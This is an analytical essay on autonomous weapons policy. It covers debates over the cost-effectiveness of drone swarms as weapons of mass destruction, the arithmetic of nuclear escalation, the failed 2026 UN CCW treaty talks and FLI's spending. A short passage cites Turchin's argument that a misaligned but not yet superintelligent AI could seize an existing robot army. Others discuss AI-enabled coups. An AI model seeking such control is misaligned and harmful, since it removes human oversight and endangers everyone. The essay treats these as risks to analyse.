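Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many people without an army or much other support. A swarm of small drones that finds its own victims might qualify. Rifles and tanks don't, because killing more people with them takes more soldiers.

He supposed that mass production could cut the price of a lethal microdrone to $100. If half of them failed, each death would take two drones, or $200, and he doubled that to cover delivery. At $400 per death, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. A 100-kiloton nuclear weapon over San Francisco would kill an estimated 200,000 people, but a country has to spend billions to get its first warhead. The drones might also fit in a 40-foot shipping container and would be hard to detect.

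Aguirre thought that people would be more willing to use drones than other weapons of mass destruction. Drones leave buildings standing, so an invader could move straight in. They can also spare children or the wounded, but the same software could pick out an ethnic group. A killer who can choose his victims may find it easier to convince himself that they deserve it.

Bogosian replied mainly that cheap drones could not fly far enough. A $100 microdrone could fly only about 100 metres, and consumer drones that could fly several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. If the drones flew at 20 km/h from a single container, they would take half an hour to reach people 10 kilometres away. By then, explosions and phone warnings would have sent people indoors. Most people are inside a building or vehicle anyway, and the drones' batteries would soon run out. An attacker could use several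 containers, but the attack would then be difficult to time. He also doubted that terrorists could obtain hundreds of thousands of drones, and pointed out that three years after *Slaughterbots*, nobody seemed to be developing such weapons.

Aguirre called this highly speculative and said it gave new technology to the defenders but not to the attackers. He mentioned the Turkish Kargu drone as evidence that somebody was developing such weapons. He was more worried about small states than terrorists, although weapons sold to a state can later end up with terrorists. Bogosian answered that if attackers improve, defenders will too.

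The range objection seriously weakens the $400 figure, which assumes that a very cheap drone can reach its victim. If a drone with enough range costs $1,000, the same arithmetic gives $4,000 per death and $400 million for 100,000 deaths. A government could still afford that, but the comparison with nuclear weapons becomes much less striking.

Matt Lerner, head of research at Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropic donors, writes in *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026) that Ukraine's drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. This real-world cost is surprisingly close to Aguirre's earlier estimate, even though soldiers at the front know that drones are coming and civilians in a city would not. But Ukrainian units attack soldiers a few at a time, close to their own lines, so their costs are little evidence of whether anyone could deliver 200,000 drones to a city at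 once.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke (2022) compared Aguirre's figures with the cost of existing weapons. Estimates for a North Korean nuclear warhead range from $18 million to $53 million, and an American Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million. A $40 million swarm would therefore cost about as much as one nuclear missile. They concluded that swarms would be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically, and that some states might find swarms easier to get because they require no uranium or plutonium.

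Maas and his co-authors counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed at least a million people across several regions. Killing that many would take two million drones and $400 million on Aguirre's assumptions. People bought about five million consumer drones in 2020, so the number isn't absurd, but a government would have to take over much of an industry. Maas and his co-authors thought this unlikely in the near future, partly because of a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy only 2,000 attack drones in a decade. Russia and Ukraine have since used attack drones in large numbers, so production is probably less of an obstacle than it seemed.

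Killing everyone would be far harder. Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), calculated that ten billion drones at $30 each would cost $300 billion, even if every one of them reached its victim. He thought that drone swarms could become a global catastrophic risk only under these conditions:

- Basic drones cost less than $10 each, and perhaps less than $1.
- They can travel more than 1,000 kilometres, perhaps aboard larger drones.
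- Defences lag behind.
- Major powers are building swarms as strategic weapons that can kill civilians.
- AGI arrives late, so that the swarms come first.

Turchin put the chance of extinction from drone swarms at about 1%, but didn't derive the figure. He thought it much more likely that drones would make a world war worse, alongside nuclear and biological weapons.

Cheap drones could plausibly be used for a massacre, but a global catastrophe from drones alone looks unlikely. Lerner cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of a 75% chance that autonomous weapons will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. That would be horrible, but terrorists already kill that many people with bombs and guns.

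### Bogosian's case against campaigning at all

Bogosian had already set out his objections in his 2017 post *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, soon after Elon Musk and more than 100 other experts asked the UN for a ban.

Bogosian had served in a field artillery unit, and he thought people who called killing by machine uniquely immoral had an unrealistic picture of soldiers. Before an artillery strike, an observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates, and a gun crew shoots. Nobody in that chain stops to consider whether the killing is right. If innocent people die, the blame often falls on a commander who had bad procedures, and Bogosian thought an engineer could be blamed in the same way.

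He took more seriously the worry that governments will start more wars if they don't have to lose soldiers. As a student he had built a model in which half of all war deaths were civilian. In that model, robots increased total deaths only if governments saw the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of the total cost of war. He thought robots could either raise or lower total deaths. They might do more good in wars of national defence and more harm in foreign interventions, which governments can choose to avoid. He also pointed out that remotely controlled vehicles keep soldiers safe too, so a ban on autonomy wouldn't remove the temptation to start wars.

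Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the main danger is the temptation to go to war. They generously assume that the weapons obey the laws of war and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. Even so, a strong country could invade a weak one while losing few of its own soldiers, and the weak country might turn to terrorism because it could no longer deter an invader by killing soldiers. Better technology makes this worse by removing more soldiers from danger. This is a good argument, but they don't estimate how many extra wars to expect. Bogosian's model at least shows what such an estimate would have to include.

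Bogosian expected machines to react faster, which could make a crisis escalate, but he thought a destroyed machine would cause less anger than a dead soldier, and that a government could pay compensation for a drone. One commenter compared the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped push the American stock market down about 10% within minutes, before it recovered in less than an hour. The commenter said autonomous weapons might start a war by mistake and end it almost as quickly, with 100 million people dead. Bogosian replied that this would require automation all the way up to the commanders of whole theatres of war. He expected that to take a long time, since navies had cut a destroyer's crew only from about 350 to 250 in the 70 years after the Second World War.

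Another commenter worried that autonomous weapons could enable a dictatorship. If a president lost an election and refused to leave, human soldiers would probably refuse to help, but a robot army might obey whoever held the codes. Bogosian answered that machines able to organise and lead large formations would need something like general intelligence, so people could expect them to have "a decent moral compass." This answer assumes that someone has already solved the alignment problem. A third person pointed out that several narrow systems might lead an army together without any of them being generally intelligent.

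He was also unworried about a hostile AI taking over the weapons, because a superintelligence would have many other ways to gain power. Turchin partly disagrees. An AI that is dangerous but not yet superintelligent might be unable to build its own weapons, but it could take over an existing robot army instead. If Turchin is right, autonomous weapons make misalignment more dangerous, and the two causes compete less than their supporters think.

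Bogosian's post shows that autonomous weapons aren't necessarily harmful overall, which was enough to challenge campaigners who assumed they were. It doesn't show that the weapons are safe, and his reassurance about dictatorship is particularly weak.

### The nuclear calculation

Aguirre's argument about nuclear war is less vivid than the one about drone swarms, but it involves far more deaths. He expected autonomous weapons to fight each other too fast for people to intervene, and in ways neither side could predict. He also thought governments would be tempted to launch more attacks, because attacks with these weapons are cheap, put no soldiers at risk and are hard to trace. Bogosian asked how the weapons could seem safe to their users and also increase the risk of dangerous escalation, but both can be true if the users are wrong. Bogosian also suggested that the victim may be slower to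 retaliate if nobody knows who attacked.

Suppose that a war between human armies would kill N soldiers, with a probability p of turning into a nuclear war that kills M people. Expected deaths are N + pM. If machines replace the soldiers but raise the probability to q, expected deaths are qM. The machines therefore increase expected deaths if (q − p)M is greater than N. If the war would kill 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, the machines increase expected deaths if they raise the probability of escalation by more than 1 in 20,000.

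Aguirre started from estimates of a 0.5% to 20% chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, with 1 to 7 billion deaths in the first year of such a war. He supposed that autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth, for example from 0.5% to 0.55%. That increase implies between 500,000 and 140 million additional expected deaths, though he rounded the upper figure to 150 million.

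Bogosian compared this with the lives the weapons might save. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states. If automation prevented a quarter of those deaths for 30 years, it would save about 650,000 lives. Dividing that figure by the expected deaths from nuclear war gives the relative rise in the chance of nuclear war that would cancel out the lives saved.

| | Chance of nuclear war | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Cost of a 10% relative rise | Break-even rise |
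|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Aguirre's range | 0.5% | 1 billion | 5 million | 500,000 | 13% |
| Bogosian's middle figures | 10% | 4 billion | 400 million | 40 million | 0.16% |
| High end of Aguirre's range | 20% | 7 billion | 1.4 billion | 140 million | 0.05% |

At the low end of the table, Aguirre's 10% rise would take slightly fewer lives than Bogosian's saving. Everywhere else in the table, it would take far more. Bogosian accepted that a 10% rise would outweigh the saving, but thought 10% too pessimistic. He also conceded that the risk of nuclear escalation seemed much more important than some of the direct effects.

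In the middle row, the break-even rise would still be only about 0.65% even if automation prevented all 87,000 soldiers' deaths a year. In absolute terms, the weapons would cancel out Bogosian's saving if they added between 1 chance in 11,000 and 1 chance in 1,500 of nuclear war over the 30 years, whatever the chance is now.

Nobody can measure an effect that small. The weapons might also make nuclear war slightly less likely, so the low break-even point does not prove Aguirre right. In the middle row, a fall of 0.16% would save 650,000 lives, the same as Bogosian's figure. The argument therefore depends on whether one expects the weapons to raise or lower the chance of nuclear war on average, and neither Aguirre nor Bogosian had data on that.

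Later research hasn't settled whether autonomous weapons make war more likely. Mordechai Rorvig's *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* (2026) quotes a July 2025 study from RAND, an American research organisation, which concluded that AI's net effect may be to strengthen international stability. Rorvig thinks the arguments in such studies need more scrutiny. The RAND conclusion also covers AI in general, including intelligence analysis that could prevent mistakes, so autonomous weapons could still be harmful even if the net effect is good. There is more reason to expect them to raise the risk of war than to lower it, because speed and unpredictability are dangerous in a crisis. But that is a judgement, and Aguirre's 10% was only an illustration.

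### Positions between a ban and doing nothing

Aguirre proposed a treaty that starts with small anti-personnel drones. If nuclear war accounts for most of the expected deaths, that treaty may address the wrong part of the problem. Aguirre himself says accidental escalation is most likely to come from machines fighting machines.

Maas and his co-authors also saw a much higher potential for catastrophe in the combination of military AI and nuclear weapons than in drone swarms. They described six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely:

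- A state could let AI authorise launches or choose targets.
- AI could speed up a conflict, or leaders could believe that it had, so that they make decisions in a hurry.
- AI could fail in systems that nuclear forces rely on, such as electrical grids.
- False information made with AI could mislead leaders.
- Attackers could use AI to break into nuclear command systems.
- AI could help a state find its rival's nuclear weapons, for example with naval drones that track submarines, and make a first strike look attractive.

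A government could create most of these dangers without owning any autonomous weapons. They also noted that autonomous weapons had received far more public and academic scrutiny than any other military use of AI. By the usual test of neglectedness, an extra researcher would probably do more good working on nuclear command.

Founders Pledge reached a similar conclusion in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (Ruhl 2022), which advised donors to fund research on strategic risks, meaning effects on great-power war and nuclear stability, and to support confidence-building measures. Such measures, which include exchanging information and agreeing on procedures for a crisis, make rivals less likely to misread each other. Founders Pledge thought these measures had a good record with militarily useful technology and that a legally binding ban was not the most tractable option. It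 also recommended starting with the states most likely to build the weapons, perhaps two at a time, instead of trying to include every state.

In 2026 Lerner cited Presidents Biden and Xi's public agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launches as a success for this approach. Founders Pledge had funded dialogues between Americans and Chinese before the agreement, which covers the first danger on the list above. But Maas and his co-authors had found in 2022 that few states seemed seriously interested in automating nuclear command, so the two presidents probably gave up something they didn't want. Founders Pledge is also judging its own grant, and the presidents might have agreed without the dialogues. Still, the United States and China did reach an agreement, which the major powers have not done on a general ban.

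Simmons-Edler and his co-authors would prefer a ban on weapons that decide to kill without direct human involvement, but in 2024 they thought the time for discussing full bans was passing. They recommended keeping a meaningful human presence on the battlefield, agreeing on acceptable levels of autonomy, and giving journalists and independent monitors access. They also warned that restricting chips won't stop the weapons. One advanced military drone runs on a processor rated at 100 trillion operations per second, and the threshold for American export controls at the time was 48 times higher. Autonomous weapons are therefore harder to control through chip restrictions than advanced AI, which needs large data centres.

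### Priorities in 2025 and 2026

Simmons-Edler and his co-authors complained about the attention going to AGI, arguing that concern about autonomous weapons requires fewer assumptions about future technology. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, goes further in *Safety and War*, saying that the AI safety conversation "remains silent" on the military systems that pose the greatest risks.

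The EA Forum's *Autonomous weapon* page, where effective altruists collect posts on the subject, offers some support for the complaint. It lists 12 posts from August 2017 to the end of 2025, then 15 from February to May 2026, mostly prompted by a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon. The page is incomplete, and omits Ruhl's post, but effective altruists clearly didn't discuss the subject much. That doesn't mean AGI crowded it out, since they may have found arguments like Bogosian's convincing.

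Career advice has moved further towards advanced AI. 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI first since 2016, and its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) reorganised the list around the possibility of AGI by 2030. It added AI-enabled power grabs near the top and moved nuclear weapons under great power conflict. The list had no separate entry for autonomous weapons when Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced it in January, with power-seeking AI first, extreme power concentration second and great power conflict fifth.

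80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict problem profile summary and highlights* says that making military AI safer seems promising, but that great power conflict is hard to make progress on and less neglected than some of the top problems. Neglectedness counts in favour of AI safety, since only about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, according to the organisation's *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*. But many other risks have only tens of people working on each, so neglectedness alone can't put misalignment first. The ranking depends mostly on how bad and how likely 80,000 Hours thinks an AI catastrophe is.

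Founders Pledge still supports work on both military AI and advanced AI. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explained that the organization was funding work on advanced AI because the risks were "no longer hypothetical", and gave the example of a model that can break into computer networks by itself. That year, Lerner urged donors to keep funding dialogues on military AI.

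Short timelines weaken the case for a weapons treaty, most directly because a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate is of little use if AGI arrives in four. They also make it unlikely that drone swarms will become an extinction risk, since Turchin's conditions include a long delay before AGI. The break-even point in the nuclear calculation would stay roughly the same if the yearly risks did, because over five years instead of 30, autonomous weapons would save fewer soldiers but there would also be less time for a nuclear war to start. The comparison with misalignment would change, because an AI catastrophe would then be a danger within the same few years.

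One reasonable reply is that if AGI is close, the years before it arrives could be especially tense, and a nuclear crisis would be a terrible time to be building it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which came out of a project with FLI, argues that AI risk arises from how capable tools interact with the institutions around them, not within any single domain. On that view, ranking military AI and advanced AI as separate problems makes little sense. But donors still have to choose between grants, and the argument supports work on nuclear command and crisis communication more strongly than a treaty on small drones.

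The worry about robot armies and dictatorship has gained the most support. In 2017 it was raised in a comment under Bogosian's post, but 80,000 Hours now warns that governments or militaries could use AI to seize and keep extraordinary power. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, includes AI-enabled coups in a wider list of causes for effective altruists. A treaty between states would do little to reduce this danger if it still allowed a government to use the weapons on its own people.

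## The record of the United Nations talks

States first met to discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW in May 2014, more than a year before the 2015 letter. In November 2026 they still could not agree to start negotiating a treaty. Aguirre had chosen these weapons as the easiest case for practising limits on military AI, because they were unpopular and had no strong lobby. Limits on them have nevertheless proved hard to agree, and the effort has only a few links to the governance of advanced AI.

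### The talks before 2026

The first meetings were informal. In 2016 a CCW review conference created a Group of Governmental Experts that any member state can join. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) traces the group's current work to that decision.

The group's main early product was a list of guiding principles. States agreed on ten in 2018, when the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the group, and adopted eleven in 2019. Under the principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, and people remain responsible for their use because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles ban no weapons and create no new obligations, which is probably why Russia and the United States could accept them.

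The next review conference, in December 2021, was the first real chance of a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross and several campaign groups wanted work to begin on binding rules, but governments agreed only to keep talking, as Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reported. According to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*, the notable opposition came from Russia and the United States, which were both already investing heavily in the weapons. The jamming of drones in Ukraine, which Scharre pointed to, may well explain why agreement became harder after 2022, but it doesn't explain why two major powers already opposed a treaty two months before Russia's full-scale invasion.

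Supporters then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and gives every UN member a vote, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons three years running.

| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
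| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the Geneva group's draft, with a view to negotiations |

In the full General Assembly, 166 states voted for the 2024 resolution. The resolutions passed by large majorities, but voting for a report or a two-day meeting commits a government to little. Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States voted for the first and against the third.

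The votes also had little effect in Geneva. The CCW's 2024 annual meeting, held shortly after the committee vote, ended without notable progress, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024). The next year's meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

The expert group did make progress on a draft text. In 2023 states had told it to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised the draft from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW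 GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots.

The chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report didn't reflect all the progress the group had made, but thought it good enough to start negotiating from. So supporters went into the November conference, which had the power to open negotiations, with a text and a growing number of allies.

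### The Seventh Review Conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations, according to the Associated Press (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had hoped for a legally binding agreement before the end of the year. Le Poidevin reported on the opening day, Monday 16 November, that the United States and Russia looked set to resist negotiations (*US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, 2026).

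Russia first disputed the agenda. It objected to the presence of observers and kept out even the European Union. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) covered the dispute over observers that evening. Citing Politico and NPR, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that delegates then continued in informal sessions to get around the Russian veto, and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

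Support for a treaty was nevertheless broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's own count midweek, and a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), put the number at around 100. The CCW has 128 members. A clear majority backed a specific proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

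The majority then spent two days making concessions. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes to the text.

| Time | Wording on the table | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | States would begin work on a treaty |
| Thursday evening | The same proposal in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" | Every operative part is in dispute |
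| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption | The result may not be a treaty |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | No reference to binding force |
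| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No negotiation, prohibitions or restrictions |

The term "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework, with five protocols on particular weapons. The Associated Press confirmed that states had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but had not committed to binding rules. The expert group will report back that year.

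Dropping the word "protocol" from the Geneva mandate may hurt the treaty's prospects more than changing "negotiate" to "elaborate", though the latter drew most of the attention. A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted the finished convention. But that mandate named a convention, and the committee could settle disputes by voting. The Geneva mandate names only "an instrument" and requires consensus, so states cannot make up for the missing word by majority vote.

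### Who stopped it, and how people took it

Most accounts blame Russia first. According to Løvold, Russia refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the last hours, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates said in the hallways. But Reuters and the Associated Press both confirm Russia's leading role.

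The American role is less clear. Løvold's headline blames the United States equally, and the Swiss broadcaster's report reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, lists the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate. But there is no account of an American objection in the final hours. Russia was already objecting, so the United States may not have needed to.

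Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. According to Stanciuc, the treaty's supporters softened their position at the end because they feared leaving with nothing.

Tegmark, speaking for FLI, blamed the consensus rule for an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians and humanity at risk. Officials were more positive. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, though she allowed that the glass might be half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, welcomed a significant step forward. One diplomat from a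 country that wanted a treaty told Reuters that it "could have been much worse". Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that another took comfort in the short deadline and in the fact that a protocol remained possible.

In the 2023 mandate, states asked for elements of an instrument without having settled what kind of instrument it would be. In the new mandate, three years later, they asked for the instrument itself, but its nature is still unsettled. This is progress, but at this pace a treaty would be many years away, so a favorable view of the talks is hard to share.

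### FLI's part in the diplomacy

FLI focused mostly on the countries that might form a majority. It brought *Slaughterbots* to Geneva in November 2017, where delegates to the CCW could watch it. It advised Costa Rica on a regional conference in February 2023, at which more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding treaty. In September 2026, two months before the review conference, it co-sponsored a forum in New York to build momentum for negotiations.

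This kind of work shows signs of achieving its aims. Brazil, Mexico and Panama were three of the seven countries that proposed negotiations in November, and Brazil had spoken for the 42 states in 2025. Project Ploughshares also describes regional forums from Latin America to Africa issuing joint calls for regulation. But Latin American governments have pushed for disarmament since they created a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1967, and the Red Cross, Stop Killer Robots and the Austrian government were lobbying for the same thing. FLI can claim some credit for the majority, but it can't say how much.

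About 100 states wanted a treaty, and another 20 would not have changed the result, because the objections came from a few countries with large armies or arms industries. Films, regional conferences and forums seem to have done little to persuade governments that plan to build autonomous weapons, though they are good at persuading those that don't.

The same record is only weak evidence on the credibility claim. Six governments were willing to put their names next to FLI's at the New York forum, so the campaign had not made FLI an embarrassment to them. But a forum of sympathisers provides no evidence of FLI's standing with the governments that opposed a treaty, which matters more for AI governance because the United States is one of them.

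### What carried over to advanced AI

Supporters of the test-case claim expected people, wording and institutions to move from the weapons talks into the governance of advanced AI. The best example is Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the expert group when it agreed on its first ten principles in 2018. In 2022 he became the Secretary-General's envoy on technology. His office supported the UN's advisory body on AI, whose 2024 report recommended an international scientific panel, and the General Assembly created such a panel in 2025. This is very close to what Scharre meant by institutional muscle memory. FLI had little to do with it, since India's ambassador would have chaired the group even without the 2015 letter.

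The General Assembly limited its scientific panel on AI to the non-military domain. The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts systems used only for military purposes. Aguirre had hoped that a weapons treaty would fill this gap, but governments have instead written most of their civilian AI rules to exclude military uses.

The Bletchley summit of November 2023 was the first large meeting of governments about the dangers of the most advanced AI. Britain hosted it, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union. The declaration refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is diplomatic language for misalignment. It lists "appropriate human oversight" as desirable, but it doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control" or mention autonomous weapons.

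FLI attended the Bletchley summit, as did Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who had both signed the 2015 letter. But by then FLI was much better known for its call to pause the training of large models, and Hassabis was running one of the leading AI companies. All three would have been obvious guests even without the campaign against autonomous weapons. The summit's method also differed from the CCW's. Britain chose whom to invite, asked for no binding commitments and had a declaration within about five months of announcing the meeting.

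The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 looks like a better candidate, because it is about human control over a military decision, the use of nuclear weapons. Its language resembles that of the weapons talks, but the Biden administration had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the wording may have come from there. The dialogues between Americans and Chinese that Founders Pledge funded may also have influenced the statement. If they did, work on military AI led to an agreement between the two leading AI powers, but through private conversation rather than the CCW or a campaign for a ban.

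On 30 November 2026, nine days after the Geneva conference ended, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a compact on the subject. The timing and shared theme suggest a link to the Geneva talks, but they are weak evidence, because people could decide that humans should control machines without having followed twelve years of arms control talks. Better evidence would be a drafter who had worked on both, or a passage taken from the expert group's text. The EU diplomats had also just named Britain among the countries resisting binding rules on weapons, so British officials can evidently support human control of AI in general without wanting a treaty that requires it of their own armed forces.

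The phrase "meaningful human control" is a poor way to trace the campaign's influence, because the Geneva negotiators moved away from it after campaigners popularised it. Their 2025 draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase has survived better among people who worry about AI in general. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal that scientists and politicians launched during the General Assembly's session in September 2025, lists weapons that kill without meaningful human control among its examples of what to prohibit, alongside AI systems that copy themselves. So the weapons issue did become part of a broader argument about which uses and abilities of AI should be off limits, though the appeal does not bind any government.

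### What the failure is evidence of

The record suggests that Aguirre overestimated how easy these weapons would be to regulate. Russia and the United States opposed a treaty in 2021 and again in 2026. Between those dates the weapons became far more useful, a major war began in Europe and a different party took over the White House, so the opposition doesn't seem to have depended on the circumstances of either year. In 2026 the opponents refused even to promise negotiations, although that promise would not have committed them to any particular treaty terms.

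Aguirre could reply that nobody has tried the narrow treaty he proposed, since the November proposal concerned autonomous weapons in general. A narrow ban might attract less opposition, and the United States might accept more than it did in Geneva. But a narrow ban probably wouldn't have helped with Russia, whose delegation objected to holding any negotiations.

Tegmark and Løvold instead conclude that the fault lay with the forum rather than the idea of a treaty. A large majority of states wanted a treaty and would now be negotiating one under almost any voting rule. The Express Tribune reports that some observers and former military officials also think states should be ready to start a process elsewhere. Besides the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, another precedent is the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states negotiated through the General Assembly. Beatrice Fihn,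 the founder of Lex International, led the campaign for that treaty.

The consensus rule lets a single state block a treaty, but states adopted all five of the CCW's existing protocols under that rule. These include the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed before any army had made much use of them. Without the rule, some states would still object to a treaty. Moving to another forum would remove Russia's veto, but it would leave Russia, the United States and Israel outside the treaty, perhaps along with several American allies. No country that possesses nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty banning them.

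A treaty without the most powerful countries could still do some good as humanitarian law, but it would be much less useful as preparation for governing advanced AI. For that purpose, it was supposed to show that those countries can agree to limit themselves. Without them, it would show only that states with little to give up can agree among themselves.

The failure may also have less to do with AI than either side assumes. Burkhalter (2026) notes that several humanitarian disarmament treaties have suffered setbacks in recent years and that several countries have withdrawn from the ban on anti-personnel mines. If governments are abandoning limits on a weapon as simple as a landmine, their refusal to limit autonomous weapons is weak evidence that AI is especially hard to govern. That should make people a little less pessimistic about what the Geneva talks imply for AGI, but anyone who negotiates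 about AGI in the next few years will face the same governments and the same reluctance to accept limits.

Some people think the failure is useful as a guide to future AI agreements. About seven months before the conference, Electe's *The Treaty That Explains Everything* (2026), a newsletter article, predicted that the treaty would fail and called the reason the best predictor of how global AI regulation would go. The record gives this view some support. The major powers accepted the non-binding 2019 principles, Bletchley declaration and statement on nuclear launches, but they have refused binding rules on weapons at two review conferences. Someone planning an agreement on advanced AI should expect the same countries to sign statements readily and resist obligations.

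But the failure supports the test-case claim only if a later negotiator has learned from it, and Burnham, the best candidate so far, is not an encouraging example. The most obvious lesson of the CCW is to avoid a forum in which one determined country can block the rest. Burnham has chosen the G20, which normally adopts its declarations by consensus and has Russia as a member. That may be fine if Burnham wants only a statement of principle, but it would be a strange choice for someone who had watched the Geneva talks and wanted a treaty.

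## Where the money went

What the campaign took from other work matters more if it achieved little in Geneva. According to the diversion claim, this included money that would otherwise have gone to work on misalignment. FLI paid for both kinds of work, so its accounts allow a rough test of this claim. But they give no figure for weapons work in any year, so we can only work out the most FLI could have spent on it.

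### The first safety grants

FLI's first large sum was for safety research. Elon Musk pledged $10 million in January 2015, and on 1 July FLI announced about $7 million in grants to 37 teams, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a machine-written reference page whose smaller figures are approximate. The weapons letter came out four weeks later, so it can't have diverted money from those grants.

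Nearly 300 teams had applied. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation close to effective altruism, added $1.186 million because there were more good proposals than money. Safety researchers could therefore have used more money in 2015, but at least one other donor was willing to provide it.

A little of the safety money paid for work on weapons. Heather Roff received roughly $100,000, under 2% of the round, to study meaningful human control of autonomous weapons. Another grantee, Peter Asaro, wrote papers on robotic weapons and on robots in policing. The *2017 Making a Difference Annual Report* of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists both among its AI safety publications. Asaro is now vice-chair of the coalition against autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025). FLI's research priorities already included autonomous weapons, so it would be a stretch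 to call these grants a diversion.

### The most FLI could have spent on weapons

FLI spent $1.95 million in 2017, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. FLI's annual report lists 61% of that spending under AI research projects and 26% under outreach and education. Conferences, nuclear projects and project support made up the other 13%.

A film, a website and an open letter would naturally count as outreach. FLI's outreach budget was 26% of $1.95 million, or about $510,000, and research projects received 61%, or about $1.19 million. If all its spending on autonomous weapons came from the outreach budget, FLI spent at most 43 cents on weapons for every dollar it spent on safety research.

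Spending on weapons work could have exceeded this limit, since some of it may have come under project support, and Asaro's papers came under research. But all spending outside research totaled only $760,000.

FLI must have spent less than $510,000 on autonomous weapons work, because the outreach budget paid for many other things. Most of it went to FLI's general website and educational videos. That year FLI also translated 55 web pages into nine languages, produced a podcast, made a video for the UN talks on banning nuclear weapons and ran an online survey about superintelligence. Its separate website on autonomous weapons was live for only the last month and a half of the year. But *Slaughterbots* may have been expensive, and FLI has not published what it cost. Anything from $100,000 to $400,000 seems possible.

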